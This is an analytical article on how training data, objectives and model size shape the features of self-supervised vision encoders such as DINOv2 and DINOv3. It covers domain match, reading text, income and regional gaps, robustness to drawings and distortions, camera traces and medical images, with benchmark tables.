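| Task | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, YFCC100M | FID to ImageNet | FID to YFCC100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
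| Car models | 41.9 | 25.2 | 143.4 | 174.3 |
| Flowers | 86.5 | 70.3 | 192.9 | 214.8 |
| Pets | 86.5 | 43.8 | 88.9 | 145.8 |
| Food | 73.8 | 64.0 | 114.9 | 154.5 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

ImageNet was closer to the first four tasks and gave better features for all of them. YFCC100M was closer to Places365, the only task where its features were not clearly worse. It was ahead there only with the convolutional network, by a little over a point, although Hammoud and colleagues describe it as the better choice for that task. With the transformer, the two collections tied under MoCo v3, and ImageNet was half a point ahead under SimCLR.

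Distance seems to predict fairly well which collection will work better, but it is a poor guide to how much better. By a second measure, computed from DINOv2's activations, the car photographs were 7.05 from ImageNet and 7.12 from YFCC100M, even though accuracy differed by 17 points. Both measures also depend on networks trained largely on ImageNet or similar pictures, so they may be unreliable for tissue slides or galaxies.

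These results apply to short training runs. DINOv2's largest model processed about 1.9 billion images, roughly 20 times the budget here. The budget mattered a great deal. The convolutional network scored 69.8% when trained on half of ImageNet with three times the computation, compared with 65.9% when trained on all of ImageNet with the original budget. A network that sees each of 98 million photographs only once may just need longer training.

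*When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) also found that replacing some in-domain images with images from another domain made the features worse, even for Places365. It suggests that very diverse data may make the training task too easy. If a batch has one sparrow, one truck and one pizza, a network can match two crops of the sparrow by colour alone, whereas in a batch of only sparrows it has to use the markings. This conjecture is about methods that compare images within a batch, so it may apply less to DINOv2, which compares the outputs of a student network and a teacher network.

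### What the seed datasets bought

Web-DINO is a family of encoders trained with DINOv2's code and settings on different data. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained it on two billion web images from the MetaCLIP collection. Other researchers had assembled that collection to train models on images with captions, but Web-DINO was trained only on the images. The smallest Web-DINO has the same architecture as the largest DINOv2 and processed about as many images, so the data is the main difference between them, apart from a final high-resolution training phase that only DINOv2 had.

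Replacing a collection built around ImageNet with a broad sample of the web changed the encoder's scores surprisingly little. Web-DINO, trained on the web sample, scored 84.7% on ImageNet, and DINOv2 scored 86.0%. On 16 sets of questions about pictures, which a language model answered from the frozen features, Web-DINO averaged 49.0 and DINOv2 averaged 49.3.

Larger differences appear on particular subjects. Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv2 with the largest Web-DINO, which has about six times as many weights. On the bird photographs of CUB, DINOv2 scored 91.6% and Web-DINO 78.9%. On the harder Oxford landmark searches, DINOv2 scored 58.2 and Web-DINO 31.2. Birds and Oxford landmarks were among DINOv2's seeds, and ImageNet also has dozens of bird species. The largest Franca encoder, trained on another web collection, scored 78.4% on the birds, almost the same as Web-DINO.

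DINOv2 had no advantage on cars and aircraft, although both were also seeds. Web-DINO scored 95.0% on cars against DINOv2's 94.6%, and 88.8% on aircraft against 88.5%. Perhaps the web already has plenty of well-photographed cars, or Web-DINO's larger network made up for the lack of seeds.

People disagree about whether seeding is a good idea. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises DINOv2 and DINOv3 for using benchmark images both as queries and as training data, sometimes repeated a hundred times, and warns that this may make the models fragile on other kinds of data. It recommends large, diverse collections with very little curation. Hammoud and colleagues advise practitioners to choose pretraining images that resemble the task when they can, but consider such a match unfair when testing a training method, because the scores then partly measure how well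 the data fits the benchmark.

DINOv2's score of 91.6% on birds is good evidence that it is useful for identifying birds. It is weak evidence about how well the model handles beetles under a microscope, because Meta sought out bird pictures for the training data but not microscope images of beetles.

### Why rare images might teach less

DINOv2's losses don't use categories, but the way they work suggests three reasons why a category's frequency in the training data could still matter. All three are conjecture, because none of the experiments above isolates frequency from other factors.

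Suppose that the training images fall into kinds, that kind $c$ has a share $\pi_c$ of the data, and that $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the average loss on that kind. Ignoring interactions within a batch, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{L}_c$$

If X-rays make up one in 10,000 training images and start with a similar loss to the rest, halving their loss reduces the total about as much as a 0.005% improvement on everything else. When the network has limited capacity, training will therefore favour distinctions that help with common images. The X-rays' small share of the total loss matters more here than lack of exposure, since they would still come up about 190,000 times in DINOv2's 1.9 billion draws.

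The prototypes may matter more. DINOv2 has about 128,000 of them, and the Sinkhorn-Knopp step pushes training to use them evenly. If use were perfectly even, a kind of image that made up a tenth of the training data could fill 12,800 prototypes, while X-rays, at about one image in 10,000, could fill about 13. The image-level loss would then reward the network for sorting X-rays into 13 groups, with little reward for finer distinctions. In practice, the limit is much looser because the step works on one batch at a time and splits each image among several prototypes. Users also discard the prototypes and keep the underlying features, which may contain finer distinctions.

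KoLeo, the term that pushes near neighbours apart, can separate two X-rays from each other only when both are in the same group. DINOv3 applies it to groups of 16 images. The chance that a group holds two X-rays is about

$$\binom{16}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

During training, DINOv2 pushes each image's features away from those of the most similar image in its group. If one training image in 10,000 is an X-ray, and a batch of 4,096 images is split into 256 groups, two X-rays fall in the same group about once in 3,300 batches. For a kind of image that makes up a tenth of the data, nearly half of all groups contain at least two. An X-ray is therefore usually pushed away from a different kind of image, which may be a grey photograph of a tree.

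The evidence on frequency is better for encoders trained with captions than for DINOv2, which has no captions to count. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) counts how often the captions of a 400-million-image collection mention each ImageNet category, then sorts the categories into 25 groups by frequency. Accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Sampling rare concepts more often improved accuracy on them with half as many training images, and accuracy on common concepts fell almost not at all. But this test requires the model to match a picture with a category's name, and a rare name could cause errors even if the visual features were excellent.

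One result suggests that the training data matters less. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, trained new networks to copy DINOv2's features using only the 1.2 million pictures of ImageNet-1k. Their large copy averaged 91.0% on 12 classification tests, the same as Meta's own model of that size. A small copy trained on only 200 of the 1,000 categories lost about a point on those tests. A small copy trained only on distorted pieces of one large photograph scored 92.3% on flowers but only 43.4% on birds.

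So a network can learn to handle subjects that are missing from its own training images. But these copies were trained to match a finished DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images. A copy can learn much of what DINOv2 computes in general from its response to a picture of a wing or a petal. In ordinary pretraining, the teacher is only an average of earlier students, so it contains nothing learned from other images. The smaller copies also scored lower than Meta's small model on aircraft (65.5% against 74.4%), cars and scenes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the seeds in LVD-142M, but Meta's small model also had a larger teacher, which could account for some of it.

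### Signs, logos and written text

DINOv2 handles written text badly, even though text is common in everyday photographs. Siméoni and colleagues tested three encoders on images where reading the text helps. One of them, Meta's Perception Encoder, learned from images with captions.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 78.2 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
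| Logos (Logo-2K+) | 52.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Logos in photographs (FlickrLogos-32) | 83.6 | 86.3 | 99.0 |
| Shop products (RP2K) | 91.4 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Products (Products-10K) | 70.8 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Products (SOProducts) | 57.6 | 65.2 | 80.7 |

Siméoni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the lack of captions, which makes it harder for the model to learn what written characters stand for. The lack of captions can't be the only cause, because DINOv3 had none either and still closed 82% of the gap on Logo-2K+. It closed only 18% on FlickrLogos-32, and on RP2K it overtook the Perception Encoder. DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in both size and data, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. DINOv3's Instagram images presumably include many brands, which would help with logos.

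Fan and colleagues ran a much better controlled experiment. They trained a two-billion-weight Web-DINO on all the MetaCLIP images, and a same-sized CLIP model, which learns by matching pictures to text, on the same images with their captions. They then used a small vision-language model to find the images that contained readable text (50.3%) and those that contained charts, tables or documents (1.3%), and trained Web-DINO again on each subset. Every run processed two billion images, counting repeats, so each picture in the smallest subset appeared about 77 times.

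To test the encoders, Fan and colleagues froze them and trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer questions from their features.

| Encoder and training images | Reading, average | Charts (ChartQA) | Text recognition (OCRBench) | Documents (DocVQA) | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 26.0 | 72.2 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 19.0 | 72.8 |
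| Web-DINO, images with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 73.0 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 70.7 |

With the same images, training with captions raised the reading average by 9.3 points. Changing the images added 13.6 points, enough for an encoder trained without captions to overtake CLIP. An encoder can therefore learn features that support reading without captions, but it learns them more slowly from a general collection, where text is only one of many things in a picture.

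The comparison favours Web-DINO somewhat, since Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images. CLIP also stayed ahead on OCRBench, the test closest to plain word recognition. Most of Web-DINO's lead came from charts and documents, the kinds of images it was trained on. The language model had also had plenty of training, so the result shows that the features contain information about text, but not that a linear probe could extract it.

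At this size, specialising lowered the score on general questions by only about two points. A version with half as many weights had a larger drop, from 37.3 to 21.3 on MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, after training on charts and documents. The milder filter appears to have raised the score on knowledge questions by 4.6 points, but that gain depends on a mathematics score of 31.4, which may well be a copying error because it is double the score without the filter and identical to the ChartQA score printed beside it.

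Whether larger models scored better on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, depended on their training data. Web-DINO trained on the web images improved from 9.4 with one billion weights to 23.6 with seven billion, but when trained on ImageNet-1k it stayed between 4.4 and 4.9 at every size from one to five billion. DINOv2 scored 5.5, about the same as an encoder trained on ImageNet alone.

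The training objective also affects what the features can do. Fan and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the hidden pixels of a picture, on the same web images without captions. With one billion weights, it scored 16.4 on OCRBench, against Web-DINO's 9.4, but it did worse on most other kinds of question. One possible reason for the higher score is that reconstructing a hidden letter requires information about its exact shape. DINOv2's image-level loss instead trains the network to produce similar features for a crop with a shop sign and a crop of the pavement below it, which does little to make the network encode the sign's text.

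For text, the training data seems to be the largest single cause measured so far, with captions and the objective also contributing. It is less certain whether the same filtering would fix DINOv2's trouble with logos, because Fan and colleagues tested charts, documents and text in photographs, but not logo classification.

### Homes by income and region

On Dollar Street, which shows 94 kinds of household object in 289 homes, Oquab and colleagues put DINOv2's shortfall at 25.7% for Africa and 31.7% for low-income homes. Their own table does not support those figures. Computed as the drop relative to the better-scoring group, the gaps are

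$$\frac{89.7 - 74.0}{89.7} = 17.5\%, \qquad \frac{90.5 - 67.4}{90.5} = 25.5\%$$

Siméoni and colleagues also give the regional gap for DINOv2 as a little over 17%. The same calculation for their own model, and for SEERv2, an older Meta encoder trained on a billion Instagram images, gives:

| Encoder | Africa | Europe | Relative gap | Low income | High income | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
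| SEERv2 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 23.0% | 59.7 | 86.6 | 31.1% |
| DINOv2 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 17.5% | 67.4 | 90.5 | 25.5% |
| DINOv3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 15.4% | 69.6 | 90.9 | 23.4% |

DINOv3 is more accurate than DINOv2 for every group, and the gaps in accuracy between groups are smaller, but the ratios between their error rates have barely changed. DINOv2 got 32.6% of the photographs from low-income homes wrong and 9.5% of those from high-income homes, a ratio of 3.4. For DINOv3 the figures are 30.4% and 9.1%, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio between Africa and Europe is 2.5 for both models.

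The evidence for blaming the training data is much weaker here than for text, because none of these comparisons changed the share of pictures from poorer homes while keeping everything else the same. Oquab and colleagues describe SEERv2's training images as geographically diverse, yet it has the widest relative gaps of the three models. Its architecture and training method also differ from the others'. Even geographically diverse images may not include the relevant objects, since a photograph posted from Lagos may show a restaurant or a wedding. Dollar Street tests models on household objects such as stoves and toothbrushes, and Instagram may have few pictures of those from poor households in any country.

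## How well do the features hold up on unusual pictures of familiar things?

Someone who trains a probe on ordinary photographs will sooner or later give it a pencil drawing, a blurred snapshot or a chair lying on its side. The right label is still among the probe's outputs, so the answer can be correct if the encoder gives the odd picture features similar to those of an ordinary one. The usual test is to train a linear probe on ImageNet's photographs and then apply it unchanged to other pictures of the same kinds of object. Five collections are in common use. Two of them, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, consist of difficult photographs. The other three change the look of the picture:

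- **ImageNet-R:** renditions, such as paintings and sculptures
- **ImageNet-Sketch:** black-and-white sketches
- **ImageNet-C:** ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur, artificial weather or digital damage

All five lie outside the task distribution, which contains only ordinary photographs, but they may not lie outside the pretraining distribution of an encoder trained on web images.

### Hard photographs, drawings and damaged images

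Oquab and colleagues ran this test on four sizes of DINOv2. The ImageNet-C column shows error, so lower is better there. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on two billion captioned web images.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 81.1 | 33.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 54.4 |
| DINOv2, base | 84.5 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
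| DINOv2, large | 86.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 59.3 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2, giant | 86.5 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 28.2 |
| iBOT, large | 82.3 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 43.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 86.2 | 63.8 | 87.8 | 66.4 | 45.3 |

The smallest DINOv2 is 5.4 points behind the largest on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 42.4 points behind on ImageNet-A. Even the two largest versions, which differ by 0.2 points on ImageNet, differ by 3 to 5 points on the hard photographs and drawings. A small encoder's ImageNet score therefore understates the risk of using it on unusual pictures.

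Training method matters as well as size. Meta trained the smaller DINOv2 models to copy the largest one. When Oquab and colleagues instead trained a large model from scratch, it averaged 69.5 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and Sketch, compared with 74.5 for a model of the same size trained to copy the largest.

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP score almost the same on ImageNet, but DINOv2 is 12 points ahead on hard photographs and handles damaged images far better, while OpenCLIP is 9 points ahead on renditions. This fits what we know of their training data, since DINOv2's collection is mostly ImageNet and similar pictures, which are overwhelmingly photographs. But OpenCLIP was also trained on captions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the images and how much from the captions.

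Siméoni and colleagues repeated the test on DINOv3 and its competitors, including two recent encoders trained with text (Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2).

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 22.7 |
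| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 31.2 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 40.0 |

The same DINOv2 model scores 75.9 on ImageNet-A in the first table and 81.7 in the second. This is mainly because Oquab and colleagues used images of 224 × 224 pixels, while Siméoni and colleagues used 448 × 448, which gives four times as many patches. There must be some other difference too, because Oquab and colleagues' own probe reached only 86.7 on ImageNet at the larger size, while Siméoni and colleagues report 87.3. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. DINOv3's 86.9 on ImageNet-A is 11 points above the DINOv2 score in the first table, but the like-for-like gain is 5.2 points.

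DINOv3 more than halves DINOv2's error rate on renditions and cuts it by over a third on ObjectNet. It nearly matches the Perception Encoder, which was trained with captions, on hard photographs and drawings, and beats it on damaged images. So an encoder can learn to handle drawings about as well without captions as with them. Size, data and training method all changed between DINOv2 and DINOv3, so it is harder to say what caused the improvement.

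Training on a broad web collection is not enough to make an encoder this robust. Web-DINO, one of the two encoders trained this way, scores higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet but 10 points lower on ImageNet-A, despite being much larger. Franca, the other, scores far lower than DINOv2 on every test, including the one on drawings, which its web collection presumably contains.

### Finding objects and matching points

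All these scores come from whole-image classification. COCO-O is the corresponding test for object detection, where the model has to draw a box around each object and name it. It has the same categories as the standard COCO collection but shows them under six kinds of shift. Siméoni and colleagues froze DINOv3 and trained a detector with 100 million weights on top of it, first on the larger Objects365 collection and then on COCO.

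| Detection system | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.6 | 66.4 | 36.8 |
| Perception Encoder, spatial version | 65.3 | 64.0 | 34.7 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | 34.3 |

The first two columns are mean average precision, out of 100. The third needs some explanation. A better model usually does better on every test, so a high score on strange pictures may reflect only general quality. *Effective robustness* removes that part. Researchers plot the standard score of many ordinary models against their score on the shifted test and fit a line, $\beta$. They then ask how far above the line a particular model $f$ lies:

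$$\text{ER}(f) = a_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(a_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports a CLIP model that scored 68.34% on ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the CLIP model scored 44.78%. The difference of about 31 points is its effective robustness.

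The published robustness figures for COCO-O match the COCO-O score minus 0.45 times the COCO score, to within 0.1. For DINOv3 that gives 66.4 − 0.45 × 65.6 ≈ 36.9. DINOv3, the Perception Encoder and EVA-02 score nearly the same on COCO, so DINOv3's lead on COCO-O is almost entirely extra robustness. But its frozen encoder has 6.7 billion weights, against 1.9 billion for the Perception Encoder and 300 million for EVA-02, and size alone might account for the lead. DINOv3 scored slightly higher on COCO-O than on COCO, so the shifted pictures can't be much harder overall.

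Another test of patch features is to find the same point in two pictures, such as the left ear of two different cats. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) measured this under adverse conditions. DINOv2 had a relative robustness of 92.25%, against 88.00% for features from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion was still more accurate in absolute terms, at 60.84% to DINOv2's 55.42%. Absolute accuracy matters more when choosing between them, because a model can keep more of its original accuracy under adverse conditions and still be the less accurate of the two.

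### Unfamiliar to the probe or to the encoder?

Researchers often call these tests "out-of-distribution" without naming the distribution. One of DINOv2's own tests shows why that causes trouble. Oquab and colleagues trained a depth decoder on NYU Depth, a set of indoor scenes, and applied it to SUN RGB-D. They call this out-of-domain generalisation, and for the decoder it is. But both datasets were among DINOv2's seeds, so the encoder had learned from pictures chosen to resemble them. (Oquab and colleagues also describe the SUN RGB-D pictures as outdoor, although the collection is one of indoor scenes.)

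The largest DINOv2 with a DPT decoder still scored well, with a depth error of 0.279 on NYU and 0.338 on SUN RGB-D, where the best earlier system had 0.421. Its error was 33% lower than OpenCLIP's on NYU, but only 17% lower on SUN RGB-D. Oquab and colleagues also show depth maps and segmentations of paintings and animals that look convincing, but these are a few selected examples without measurements.

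The five ImageNet collections raise the same problem. Their categories are among the most familiar to DINOv2. Oquab and colleagues did not use ImageNet-A, -R, -C or Sketch as seeds, but removing near-copies of test images still leaves other drawings, paintings and blurred photographs in the training data.

Unusual pictures of familiar things are common on the web. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 random pictures from LAION, a public web collection, as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. In a version of LAION with 200 million images, at least 7.9%, or 16 million, were renditions, and a less strict threshold gave 13.9%. For ImageNet's training set, the two estimates were 0.4% and 1.2%. A model trained on LAION therefore sees renditions such as sketches much more often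 than one trained on ImageNet-1k.

### What happens when the drawings are removed

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) began by showing that CLIP does better on test pictures that resemble its training data. It correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates.

They then removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test picture $t$, they found its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, and deleted every LAION image $x$ that was more similar than that:

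$$s(t, x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x')$$

After this, the remaining collection was no closer to the test than ImageNet is. For Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The model that scored 44.8% is the one in the worked example above, and it is still about 31 points above the line. Deleting the close matches for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. So CLIP's accuracy did not come mainly from having trained on close matches to the test pictures.

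But the deletion left most of the drawings in place. If the test had a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of other animals and objects. The 2024 study found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection was still renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore used their classifiers to build a set of 57 million images that are almost all photographs. They trained one CLIP model on it and others on sets of the same size that included drawings.

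| Training images (57 million each) | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Taking out the drawings barely changed accuracy on photographs but cut accuracy on renditions almost in half. Many of the rendition tests contained some ordinary photographs, and the drop was larger once these were removed, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 17.8%. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs doesn't seem to make up for missing drawings, though it does help a little. A model with more photographs in its training set needed fewer drawings to reach a given score.

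The two studies' findings are consistent. A model trained on many drawings can recognise a drawing of something new, but a model trained on almost none has much more trouble with drawings of anything. CLIP's high scores on Sketch and ImageNet-R therefore mostly reflect training on that kind of picture.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same to hold for DINOv2 and DINOv3. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained on the same images had similar effective robustness whatever the training loss, including one model that learned without labels and was then fine-tuned. This is a decent reason to think the drawings in DINOv3's Instagram pool contribute a lot to its score of 91.1 on ImageNet-R.

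Seeing drawings in training may also help DINOv2 less than it helps CLIP. CLIP learns to match both a drawing and a photograph of a dog to the word "dog", which links the two images. DINOv2's image-level loss compares crops of a single picture, so nothing explicitly pulls the drawing towards the photograph. Seeing many drawings should help the encoder tell them apart, but a probe trained on photographs benefits only if a drawn dog and a photographed dog get similar features. That may depend more on the size of the network or on the colour distortions used in training, which make colour a less useful cue. Franca's weak scores on drawings suggest that having them in the data is not enough. Training a DINO model on the photographs-only set released by Mayilvahanan and colleagues would test this directly.

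The missing captions also affect how to interpret the 22%. Unlike the probe on DINOv2, CLIP has to match each picture with a category name. Some of the photographs-only CLIP's difficulty may have been in connecting drawings with words, a connection that a label-free encoder doesn't learn.

### Distortions that the web doesn't have

Like the drawing tests, ImageNet-C is a weaker test of unfamiliar images than it used to be. When it came out in 2019, noisy and heavily compressed pictures were new to models trained on ImageNet, but they are common in web collections. DINOv2's training also adds some of the damage that ImageNet-C tests, including blur and colour shifts, which may be why its error on the benchmark is so much lower than OpenCLIP's.

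In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make a test that would be new even to web-trained models. They took 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and distorted them in six artificial ways, each at five strengths. *Mosaic* replaces each tile of a grid with another small picture of the same average colour. *Vertical lines* redraws the image as short strokes, and *glitched* shifts strips of it sideways and separates the colours. *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares. The other two cover the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with patches from other photographs.

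To check that the result was unfamiliar, they measured its Fréchet distance from LAION using CLIP's features. The distance was about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 |
| CLIP, huge, fine-tuned | 57.3 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 |
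| BEiT v2, large | 47.7 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 |

The best models beat the best person overall, mostly because they do better on the checkerboard and the two kinds of covering. On the other three distortions, they and the best person perform about equally. Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on covered objects partly by using whatever background still shows, which is not the robustness most users want. The figures for covered objects also need some caution because the paper's averages disagree. In one table the CLIP model averages 64.4% with shapes and 24.6% with patches, but the paper's results for each strength average 12.3% with shapes and 45.4% with patches.

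The main comparison in LAION-C includes no scores for DINOv2 or DINOv3. The most similar models it includes are EVA-02 and BEiT v2, which also learned by filling in hidden parts of images but were then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. Their scores therefore don't show how well frozen features would do, but they do suggest that a large modern encoder can still work on images with unfamiliar kinds of damage.

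Li and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The distorted pictures therefore still held enough information to classify most of them, but the original encoder either didn't extract it or didn't pass it on in a usable form. If the encoder lost the information, retraining only the probe on its frozen features can't recover it.

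### Changing one thing at a time

Real photographs rarely differ in just one respect. A cow on a beach may be hard to recognise because of the beach, or because the cow is smaller or facing away. *PUG* (2023), a project from Meta and its academic partners, avoids this problem by rendering scenes in Unreal Engine, software made for video games. Its animal collection has every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, 215,040 pictures in all. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be responsible.

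A ResNet-50, an older kind of network, was trained on pictures of the animals against 50 of the backgrounds. It was more than 99% accurate in training and 80% accurate on the other 14 backgrounds. With only 30 backgrounds in training, accuracy dropped much further. Training on animals shown at medium size worked well for small and large ones too, but training only on small ones did not carry over well to other sizes. The network handled unusual textures better if training had included them on at least ten of the animals. Oddly, showing some animals on every background during training made the background results worse.

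This network learned from the renderings alone, so its 80% is no estimate for DINOv2, which has seen animals in a great many places. The method is still useful for frozen encoders, and *PUG* includes a second collection for testing ImageNet classifiers by pose, background, size, texture and lighting. The project also proposes a way to look at the features directly. Let $v^i$ be the change in features when animal $i$ moves from one background to another. The similarity between two animals' changes is

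$$\text{sim}(v^i, v^j) = \frac{v^i \cdot v^j}{\lVert v^i \rVert\, \lVert v^j \rVert}$$

If this measure is close to 1, the new background shifts the features of a penguin and a cat in the same direction, and a linear probe can learn to ignore that direction. If it is near 0, the background shifts their features in different directions, and a probe that classifies penguins correctly in a restaurant may fail on cats there. *PUG* applied the measure to nine models trained with text, but it needs only image features, so it would work on DINOv2 too.

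### Traces of the camera

Some changes to a picture are too small for people to notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether frozen features contain information about how a picture was taken and saved. For example, they processed ImageNet photographs with one of six levels of JPEG compression and trained a linear classifier to predict the level from the features. They did the same for sharpening, resizing and interpolation method, and tested 47 encoders.

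Encoders trained with captions kept the most information, with accuracies in some cases above 80% for compression, sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised encoders, including several versions of DINO and DINOv2, generally kept the least. Ramos and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP-like models train without strong distortions. The blur and colour distortions in DINOv2's training probably also remove many of the finer traces.

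The features also carry information about the camera that took the picture. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data, put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, and masked the central 95% of each image so that the subject could not reveal the manufacturer. From the remaining border, every caption-trained encoder identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. No self-supervised encoder reached 30%, although some were the best at predicting other camera settings.

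In the complete photographs, a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not, 70.0% of the time for CLIP, 58.3% for the self-supervised MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. If the two types are about equally common, guessing would give 50%, so the type of camera affects DINOv2's features very little.

How much harm a trace does depends on the user's data. If half the pictures of every class come from phones, the trace is mostly noise. But suppose a factory photographs its good parts with a fixed camera and its faulty ones with a phone. Because pictures from the same camera have slightly more similar features, a classifier can score well in testing by separating the cameras. When someone later photographs a good part with a phone, the trace makes the classifier more likely to label it faulty. Ramos and colleagues found that such traces can raise or lower accuracy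 considerably, depending on whether they are associated with the right class or a wrong one. DINOv2's weaker traces reduce this risk for everyday cameras, but its training distortions were not designed to remove the differences between different hospitals' scanners.

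## Do the features carry over to medical scans and microscope slides?

Frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 features work well on some medical images, such as chest X-rays, and badly on others. These models were trained on web images, and medical images mostly fall outside that distribution. Encoders trained on microscope slides of tissue do much better on slides, but many of them group images by hospital more strongly than by disease. This matters because a probe trained at one hospital often has to work at another.

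### The first tests in radiology

In *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Baharoon, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) ran over 200 tests of DINOv2 on nine public collections of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They thought its training data probably contained few or no medical images. DINOv2 still classified diseases better than the other self-supervised encoders and the CLIP models, and about as well as networks trained on ImageNet's labels. It also outlined organs well, unlike the CLIP models.

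All the encoders in that comparison were trained on everyday pictures, so it offers little evidence about whether DINOv2 could replace an encoder trained on medical images. Baharoon and colleagues chose their datasets for variety rather than clinical value, and included no tissue slides, electron microscopy or PET scans. More recent work covers both gaps.

### Where frozen DINOv3 succeeds and fails

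In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of DINOv3 (the largest has about 300 million weights) with medical encoders and specialised networks. They kept DINOv3 frozen throughout and copied each grey image into all three colour channels. For CT scans, the encoder processed one slice at a time, and a linear probe used the average of the slice features. To outline organs or tumours, they stacked the patch features and passed them to a small 3D decoder.

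| Task | Measure | Best DINOv3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | AUROC | 78.7 | BiomedCLIP, 77.7 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUROC | 87.1 | BiomedCLIP, 88.3 |
| Chest CT, 18 findings | AUROC | 79.8 | CT-CLIP, 73.1 |
| Phases of keyhole surgery | Accuracy | 77.3 | STSANet, 79.5 |
| Capsule endoscopy, 11 classes | Accuracy | 77.7 | VAPCaps, 99.3 |
| Organs and tumours in CT and MRI | Dice | 73.7 | nnU-Net, 81.4 |
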